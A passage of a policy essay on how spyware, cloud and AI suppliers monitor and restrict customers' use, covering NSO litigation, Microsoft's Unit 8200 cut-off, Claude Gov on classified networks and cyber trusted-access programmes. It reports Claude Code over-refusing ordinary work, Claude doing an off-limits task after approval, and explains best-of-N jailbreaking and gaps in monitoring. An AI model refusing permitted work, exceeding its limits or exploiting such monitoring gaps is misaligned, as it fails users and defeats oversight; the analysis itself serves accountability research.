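NSO has long maintained that governments operate Pegasus and that it only supplies the tool. WhatsApp sued NSO over a 2019 attack on about 1,400 WhatsApp users. In filings made public in November 2024, WhatsApp's lawyers cited testimony from NSO staff to argue that a customer only had to enter a phone number and that NSO's system carried out every other step. Soon afterwards, the district court held NSO itself liable. The ruling weakens NSO's claim that it only supplies the tool, though it does not show that NSO knew whose numbers its customers were entering.

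In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO Group to pay WhatsApp more than $167 million. Amnesty International hoped the verdict would deter the whole industry (*Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a “momentous win”*, 2025). In October Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the punitive damages excessive and cut the total to about $4 million, but she also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, 2025). NSO had warned her that such a ban could "force NSO out of business", the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. She refused to suspend it during the appeal. NSO is contesting the ban and her rulings on liability and damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026).

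In June 2026 Meta asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the ban. Its evidence came from a single security engineer, who had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical signatures that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp withheld the details of how he had found them, because publishing its methods would help spyware companies avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not "clear and convincing" and that WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by withholding so much (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information. Outsiders may therefore be unable to use even excellent evidence of misuse in court.

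### Cellebrite in Serbia

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces equipment that extracts data from phones they hold. In February 2024 the Serbian journalist Slaviša Milanov left his phone at the reception of a police station and noticed afterwards that its settings had changed. He took the phone to Amnesty International's Security Lab. That December, Amnesty's *A Digital Prison* reported that the Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's equipment to get into the phones of journalists and activists, and then installed spyware on some of them.

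Cellebrite investigated and announced on 25 February 2025, about ten weeks after the report was published, that it had stopped the relevant Serbian customers from using its products. This is the clearest example of a seller acting on evidence of misuse. A victim and a charity had gathered that evidence, and the announcement came a year after the police had taken Milanov's phone.

### Who finds the misuse

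The seller did not make the first public discovery in any of these cases, or in two others that came to light in 2026.

| Target | Who found the targeting | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Francesco Cancellato (Graphite) | WhatsApp | Seven weeks from infection to warning, 15 months to prosecutors' confirmation |
| 1,400 WhatsApp users (Pegasus) | WhatsApp | Found in the same year |
| Slaviša Milanov (Cellebrite) | Milanov, then Amnesty | He suspected it at once, and Amnesty published ten months later |
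| Stelios Kouloglou (Pegasus) | Citizen Lab | About three years or more |
| Giorgia Linardi (unnamed spyware) | Forensic analysts | More than five years |

The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that somebody repeatedly hacked Kouloglou's phone while he was a member of the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into spyware. Linardi is the Italian spokeswoman for Sea-Watch, another group that rescues migrants. Globalist's *Giorgia Linardi di Sea-Watch spiata con uno spyware* (2026) reports that analysts found her phone had been infected seven times from May to August 2021. Sea-Watch did not disclose the infections until November 2026.

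Outsiders probably play a smaller part in catching misuse than public cases suggest, since a seller that catches a customer privately has little reason to announce it. Some of NSO's investigations may have begun with misuse it found itself. Public cases also leave out every victim who never received a warning or never had a phone examined.

Forensic laboratories can miss infections too. In 2025 Citizen Lab could not confirm an infection on Cancellato's phone, but the prosecutors' experts later found traces of one. The same experts reported no traces on Pellegrino's phone, although Citizen Lab had already linked his iPhone to Graphite. Laboratories can publish only what the victim agrees to, and they can often identify the spyware without knowing which government used it. Identifying the customer usually requires records that the seller or the customer holds.

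The laboratories rely heavily on the warnings that Apple and WhatsApp send to users, and COPASIR wants to restrict them. It argued that a warning can expose a lawful intelligence operation, and asked parliament to consider having a public body check whether the surveillance is legitimate before a company tells its users. The concern is reasonable, because a suspected terrorist would get the same warning as a journalist. But if the Italian government had had this power in January 2025, it could have delayed or stopped the warnings that exposed its own use of Graphite.

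### How far a seller can police a state

Paragon, NSO and Cellebrite have all cut off customers, while the State Department did less in most of the weapons cases that GAO examined. The threat of being cut off may also deter some misuse that nobody hears about. An audit register that the customer cannot erase could be a much better record than an inspector's annual visit, because it covers every operation.

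Monitoring is weak because the seller does not read the records of how a customer uses its spyware. Paragon and NSO both say they learn whom a customer has targeted only if the customer cooperates, so they have to wait for outside complaints. Sellers have reasons to keep this arrangement, since governments would hesitate to buy spyware that showed a foreign company whom they were watching, and a seller that knew about the targets would find it harder to deny responsibility for them. Cloud and AI companies that supply armed forces face some of the same pressure.

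Revenue also affects whether sellers cut off customers, though the companies publish too little to show how much. A seller that turns away a doubtful new buyer loses future sales, but one that cuts off an existing buyer also loses income it already counts on. NSO said that its terminations had cost it revenue. Paragon may have sacrificed little in Italy, because AISI's contract was due to expire in November 2025 anyway and Paragon's customers in many other countries might have worried about buying from a firm caught up in a scandal over journalists. A seller that depended on one or two large governments would find it much harder to cut one off.

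Courts can give sellers a stronger reason to find out how customers use their spyware. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company that sold Predator, over the spyware's use there. According to Rijtano, it was the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The sentences are suspended pending appeal, and nobody has identified the officials who ordered the surveillance.

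A third party could read the logs. In 2023 the European Parliament recommended giving independent bodies access to the data they need to investigate abuses, notifying people who had been under surveillance, and setting up a laboratory to examine phones for free. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the committee that drafted the recommendations, told Rijtano three years later that "nothing has been done".

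## Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic's Claude in military hands

Spyware sellers say they cannot see misuse because the records are on the customer's premises. A cloud company keeps its customers' data in its own buildings, so it ought to know more. Yet Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 only after a newspaper reported what the unit was storing. Anthropic could see even less when the US military used its model Claude on classified networks. Anthropic tried to keep two limits on that use, which led to lawsuits in two American courts that have reached opposite results.

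### Unit 8200's phone recordings

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation into the use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, by Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in late 2021 and supported a plan to give it a separate, customised area of Azure. The unit then used it to record and keep millions of mobile phone calls a day made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (Arab News, 2025) cites sources who said that the unit had used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza, and that the military had used the stored material to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them afterwards.

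Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products after employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, with an outside firm doing some of the fact-finding. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms.

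Microsoft said in the same statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or the ministry's work on clouds run by other companies, so its reviews covered neither. Hossam Nasr of No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, said the company was denying harm while admitting that it lacked the information to know, according to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*.

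Nasr's criticism is fair, but the Guardian's report was more awkward for Microsoft. The recordings were allegedly on Azure, in Microsoft's own data centres, where the company had not claimed to be unable to see how customers used its services. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

### What Microsoft looked at

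On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the review's first results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers read Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open anything the Israeli ministry stored on Azure, because Microsoft does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation. The records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

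Suppose, for illustration, that the unit recorded a million calls an hour, the figure in the Guardian's headline, and that an average call lasted two minutes. Ordinary telephone audio takes up about 8 kilobytes a second, so a year of recordings would fill about 8,400 terabytes. A cloud company could notice an archive of that size in its storage records without opening any files, since it charges for the space, but it could not tell from the size alone whether the files were phone calls, drone video or backups.

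Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources had supplied information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments are Microsoft's own policy, so its ignorance of the files was at least partly a choice. Most customers want that privacy as much as buyers of spyware do, but it also protects customers who break the terms.

The two reviews also show how much a precise allegation helps. Both relied on Microsoft's staff and documents, but only the second had a particular unit and kind of data to look for. The first review, which found nothing wrong in May, was therefore weak evidence that Microsoft's customer was behaving well, just as a low count of violations is weak evidence when inspectors never check how a buyer uses its weapons.

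### What the cut-off achieved

Microsoft remotely disabled some of the Israeli ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Sellers of jeeps or missiles cannot disable their products this way. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by then. It appears to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, according to later Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services, a rival cloud, but the news agency JNS wrote that it had reportedly already done so. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian.

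Microsoft acted 50 days after the newspaper report. The delay gave it time to find evidence in its own records, but it also gave the unit time to move its data. Suspending the unit's storage on the first day might have kept the data in place, but Microsoft would have been acting against a government based on a newspaper article. A customer loses little when a supplier cuts it off if it can first copy its data to another supplier.

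Microsoft has at times exercised much closer control. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. A company that reviews each request learns what the customer wants to do, but it also gets a say in military operations, which the Pentagon later accused Anthropic of wanting.

### Claude on classified networks

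US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov in March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov is a set of models for national security customers, and the department accessed it through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's partners include Palantir, a software company that has large Pentagon contracts and uses Claude in its security products.

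Claude Gov is partly an unlocked version of Claude. Anthropic trained the government models to handle classified material, which ordinary versions may refuse to work with. By January 2026 the usage policy for military work also allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

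Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two bans. Unlike the filters on the commercial version, Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard only gives prompts a risk score and cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour. The scores are a record of use that Anthropic cannot read, just as Paragon cannot access the audit register in its spyware.

Anthropic's influence ends when it delivers the model. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it the way a software company updates a program. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before the military uses it. Any refusals that Anthropic has trained into the model remain in it on the classified network. They are the only restriction that works there without the customer's help, but Anthropic cannot see whether they are effective.

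| Service | What the company could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, for the Israeli defence ministry | Amount and location of storage, services used, its own correspondence | Subscriptions |
| Claude, commercial version | Activity that its safeguards detect | Some harmful requests as they happen |
| Claude Gov, on classified networks | Nothing directly | Nothing after delivery |

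### The raid and the question to Palantir

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, two sources said the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. At the time, Claude was the only leading AI model available on classified systems. It was unclear whether its use in the raid was connected to Palantir.

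A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, implying that it might disapprove. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir beyond routine technical matters. At a February meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth brought up the alleged exchange with Palantir, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it again, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

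The Pentagon later gave a version of the story in a sworn court declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. Michael said an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned, in a comment to a software supplier, the use of the technology in an operation. The government's records did not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and the California court treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

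The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since an official could take an engineer's "routine" technical question as an objection. If somebody at Anthropic did ask Palantir, that also suggests the company could not find out for itself by reading the military's prompts.

### "Any lawful use"

The wider dispute had begun in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

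Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. It believed Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, it objected that legislators had written the law before AI could draw so much from large amounts of information about Americans. A promise to use Claude lawfully would not have met that objection, because the surveillance Anthropic feared might be legal.

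The two sides also disagreed about what would happen in an emergency. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in December Michael asked Amodei about a hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Claude could help to stop. A Pentagon official described Amodei's reply as an offer to work it out if the military called, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

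On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, but said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported every lawful national security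 use apart from its two exceptions. The Pentagon later cancelled an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic therefore had almost no way to punish a breach. It could refuse to supply the next model, but the customer could threaten to force it to. Microsoft's position was much easier because it was an American company cutting off part of another country's ministry.

### High visibility or none

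People cited by NBC News said that Anthropic had high visibility into how the military used Claude. Before the break, a source also told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in every case. But in April, Anthropic told the court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it has "no visibility" into the Pentagon's use of Claude once the model is running in classified environments, and that it cannot switch the model off or change its behaviour.

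The statements could concern different deployments. The brief limits its claim to classified systems and to "existing arrangements". Anthropic can see more when an agency uses its commercial service. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency and outside partners to fix it. Someone describing all of the company's government work could reasonably have said that it saw a lot.

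That explanation probably covers only part of the gap. The California court found more broadly that Anthropic had no direct visibility into the military's use of its model and could not view the military's prompts. Anthropic may still learn about that use indirectly from its partners, and it told Axios that it worked closely with them to ensure compliance. The Pentagon can also let Anthropic engineers with security clearances access a deployed model under Pentagon supervision. Those engineers may see how the military uses Claude, but only to the extent the Pentagon allows.

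Anthropic's interests also changed. During negotiations, the company benefited from suggesting that its limits worked. In court, it had to show that it could not sabotage a military system, and the judges in Washington had asked both sides how Claude operates once the Pentagon has it. The court filing is still the better evidence because it rests on sworn statements. In the California case, the government offered nothing to rebut them and dropped its claim that Anthropic had back-door access. If the filing is right, Anthropic's confidence that the military had always complied must have rested largely on what the military and its contractors told it.

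### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Both laws are meant to protect the government's technology from sabotage and secret manipulation.

The California case covered the older law and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. On 27 August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government had justified its actions with a single four-page memorandum by Michael. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and was arguing only that it could not trust Anthropic. The court held that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the law on supply-chain risks.

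Officials also acted as if they did not believe the accusation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled two to one against Anthropic on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. The majority held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil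 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The August victory did not reopen the Pentagon's supply chain to Anthropic, because the second designation stands. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

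On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A veto over operations

The Pentagon mainly argues that a supplier must not hold a veto over military operations. Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let a company object to individual uses of its product. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and said it had asked for a role in approving operations. He later said the alleged request referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had allegedly said that the military would have to call them for permission to make an exception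 to one of the bans.

The argument is weak as a claim about technology, because Anthropic cannot switch off a model on a classified network. The company also denies wanting a veto and offered to rule one out in the contract. It has said its two exceptions concern broad kinds of use, and that operational decisions belong to the military. It argued in court that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

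The argument is stronger as a claim about contracts. The companies that supply Claude to the military had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If one of them feared that an operation would break the policy, it might refuse to help or stop to ask Anthropic. People can disagree about whether a weapon counts as autonomous, and an officer facing a missile attack has no time to consult lawyers. Elected governments also have a better claim than company executives to decide how a country defends itself.

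But this is an argument for choosing another supplier, and it does little to justify treating Anthropic as a saboteur. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could switch, and Amodei had offered more than once to help the military move to a competitor. The Pentagon had also known about the restrictions for over a year, and had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

American officials view conditions differently when the United States is the seller. They demand promises from drone buyers and inspect sensitive weapons, whereas Anthropic had asked for two promises but no inspections.

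### Limits that nobody can check

Critics of such limits argue that a restriction the seller cannot verify is only a promise. The evidence on Claude Gov supports them. In California, Anthropic won its point about sabotage partly by proving that it could neither monitor the military's use of the model nor stop it. It would therefore be unlikely to learn of a breach unless somebody told it.

A promise can still help by giving a military lawyer a reason to refuse a request and by making a breach easier to recognise if a whistleblower or journalist reveals it. The Pentagon evidently thought the two bans mattered, because it fought hard to remove them. But terms that allow "any lawful use" leave even less to check, because only an illegal use would breach them, and the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether a use was illegal.

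OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break on 27 February. Earlier agreements had already given military users access to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI without many of the usual safeguards, according to Axios. The new agreement allegedly included a "safety layer". In a message to staff that day, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. The message leaked, and Anthropic apologised for it. Amodei was an angry competitor, so his message is weak evidence about OpenAI's contract, but he was right to question the safety layer. OpenAI can use the layer to verify that its limits are followed only if it can read what the layer records. Anthropic learned nothing from Claude Gov's risk scores, which were a safety layer of a kind.

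Government staff could read such records instead. The Pentagon's inspector general already audits how well the department tracks weapons abroad, and staff with the right clearances could examine Claude's risk scores without giving a company any influence over operations. This would address the objection about a veto, but the government would still be checking itself.

The scores might not reveal either of the forbidden uses. A request to summarise one American's phone records looks much the same whether the user is investigating a single suspect or working through millions of people. An inspector would have to count requests across many users to see the difference. For autonomous weapons, the inspector would need to know whether a person approves the strike after Claude answers. The prompts may not show this, so the inspector would also need the weapon system's records.

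## Cyber capabilities unlocked for vetted AI customers

Anthropic and OpenAI sell hacking capabilities through trusted-access programmes, which relax safeguards for vetted customers. These programmes are the closest AI counterpart to arming a drone after delivery. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude on classified networks, but it sees much more of what security firms and banks do, because they mostly use the model on Anthropic's own service or through a cloud provider.

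OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automatic identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity product range, and has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April, giving companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft access to its unreleased Mythos model (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). The aim was to let defenders fix flaws before models of similar ability became widely available or reached attackers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The same month, Anthropic opened the Cyber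 Verification Program, which relaxed the filters on models it already sold. The programme now includes Mythos and has three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving into the top one.

### Filters and trained refusals

OpenAI has measured how much each unlock changes. Its general model GPT-5.6 Sol has two locks, a set of filters that screen requests and the refusals trained into the model itself. Blue removes the filters. Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training to make it better at specialised security tasks and less likely to refuse them. For OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company tested how often each version completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

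| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still refused them. OpenAI intends Blue for other work, such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, so the test doesn't show that Blue is useless.

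Sol already has much of the skill that Red customers want. In one OpenAI test, models had to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in). Sol with Blue beat GPT-5.6-Cyber in this test under the standard limits, but GPT-5.6-Cyber did better in another exploit-writing test. GPT-5.6-Cyber's training therefore seems to have unlocked a latent capability and added some new skill.

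Anthropic relies more on filters. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* confirms that they are the main difference between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology filters still apply to a bank's security team that gets Mythos through the program.

### Getting approved

The tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* differ in the work they allow and in who can apply:

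| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

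Suppose a small penetration-testing firm wants Red Team Access. Such firms break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. One of the firm's administrators applies on its behalf with a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and the firm's legal name, address and registration number. If the firm lacks a recognised accreditation or similar proof, it also needs:

- a business registration at least a year old;
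- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and has phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic asks for links to public registries so that it can check the evidence independently. The registries should work well for establishing who the firm is, but it is harder to confirm from outside how the firm controls its devices, and Anthropic relies on the firm's word for that.

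According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the firm would fill in a form and verify its business through Persona, an identity-checking company, before OpenAI ran its own eligibility checks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. If someone fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

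These programmes vet every customer before unlocking the capabilities, whereas the Commerce Department does nearly all of its export checks after shipment. An AI company can check everyone first because it has far fewer customers for these tools than the United States has export shipments, and because the applicants do most of the vetting work themselves.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, although the Pentagon has designated the company a supply-chain risk. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons the company might reject an organisation, including the risk of diversion and the risk that somebody could compel the customer to provide access, for example through a legal order. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement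 customers. OpenAI seems more willing to work with these sectors. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) included defence and law enforcement organisations among the company's approved users.

### Blocked work and quick approvals

Many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a typical case from April, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, refused to help look for patterns in the new settings of Git, a common tool for tracking code changes. Anthropic approved Helton for the Cyber Verification Program a few days later.

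Helton also complained that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". After approval, Claude carried out a task that Anthropic had said would remain off limits. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon.

These two accounts date from the programme's first weeks, before Anthropic added the tiers and the evidence requirements. But the two complaints in Helton's account need different remedies. Looser filters would have let the harmless request through but would not have stopped the forbidden one, while tighter filters would have blocked more requests of both kinds. Better vetting would not have prevented the forbidden task either, if Helton was the kind of genuine professional the vetting was meant to admit.

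OpenAI responded to researchers' complaints of persistent refusals with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% in OpenAI's own test suggests that the model fixed much of the problem for Red customers. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users, and says it is refining them to reduce false alarms. The strongest objections to intrusion came from large companies that did not want an AI company to store their prompts.

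### Turning it on

Once OpenAI approves the testing firm, nothing changes for its staff until somebody turns Daybreak on. For most current models, OpenAI describes the steps as follows:

1. The account's owner enables the approved tier for chosen users, or for a project, which is a separate area of the account with its own access keys. The owner cannot enable it for the default project.
2. The firm waits 10 to 15 minutes for the change to take effect.
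3. A tester turns on a Daybreak switch in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, or the firm's software asks for Daybreak access in the request it sends.
4. If the switch is off, the standard safeguards apply.

This makes a company less likely to accidentally unlock hacking skills for its whole staff, or for a customer-service chatbot on the same account. It does little to stop a dishonest tester, who can turn the switch on.

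Anthropic lets the customer's administrator turn on access by assigning the tier to a workspace or a role. On the cheaper plans access turns on automatically, and on Team plans it covers every user. In Anthropic's developer console, a company that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Few weapons contracts enforce a user limit so strictly, but the software counts accounts, so it would not detect two testers sharing one.

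A customer approved for one model may have to pass a stricter review to get the same freedom on a stronger one. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, Axios reported. According to OpenAI, Blue relaxes refusals on GPT-6 Sol but normally leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6 Astra, and the newer GPT-6.2 models require Red.

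Customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model. By default, it also accepts requests from a customer's software only if they come from internet addresses on an approved list. This resembles the lock that stops a machine tool when somebody moves it. The restriction prevents a thief from using a stolen access key elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the customer's network.

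### Who authorised the attack?

The testing firm can now ask for a working exploit against a client's web server. Both companies allow such work only on systems the customer owns or has permission to test. Anthropic also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

It is hard to tell from a log whether an attack was authorised. A security testing firm may use the same commands to break into a bank whether or not the bank has hired it. The log may name the target, but the contract that makes the attack legal is in the firm's files. In-house and government red teams test their own organisation's systems by attacking them. When they apply for access, Anthropic requires them to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. To check this later, Anthropic would have to ask for the paperwork.

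An agent can also overstep without anyone at the firm intending it. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from the model's own misbehaviour as well as from misuse. It "strongly" encourages, but does not require, Daybreak customers who use Codex to turn on auto-review, which checks certain actions before the agent carries them out and can block those likely to cause serious damage.

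### Why stored prompts matter

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Suppose each version has a 0.5% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 versions works is:

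1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

This formula also gives the odds of catching a smuggler, but here it works in the attacker's favour. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record may flag none of the 300, while software that compares them would detect that somebody had asked for the same thing 300 times.

Stored prompts also help companies detect diversion. A thief who steals a vetted customer's login looks like the customer until the pattern of work changes. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cites stolen credentials as a form of misuse the company has already seen. Searching for such changes matters more in a trusted-access programme than in ordinary traffic because the company has deliberately weakened the filters.

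Anthropic therefore requires data retention by default for everybody in the Cyber Verification Program. In July, it told customers with zero data retention to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. It normally requires 30 days of retention for Fable and Mythos, then deletes the prompts and answers unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. An attacker who spreads the work over several months could still leave too little evidence in any 30-day period to reveal the pattern.

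The exception is an organisation that Anthropic has exempted from retention for Fable or Mythos, which can also use the Cyber Verification Program for its internal work without retention. It then has weaker cybersecurity filters and leaves no stored record for Anthropic to search. The remaining filters and Anthropic's enforcement systems still cover its traffic, and the exempt customers are presumably established businesses. But the combination of weaker filters and no stored record gives Anthropic the least chance of noticing slow, careful misuse of the unlocked skills.

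### Records in the customer's own cloud

Large customers, especially in regulated industries, pushed back against the 30-day rule. OpenAI took advantage of this in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that zero data retention would continue and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* contrasted this with Anthropic's demand for 30 days of logs.

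Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it said it had developed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention until the new system was ready. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not yet generally available in early December.

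Both systems can leave the prompts in storage that the customer controls while the AI company's software looks for patterns across them. They differ in who hears about a problem:

| Arrangement | Where the prompts are | Who receives an alert | Can the AI company's staff read the prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic | Yes, if flagged |
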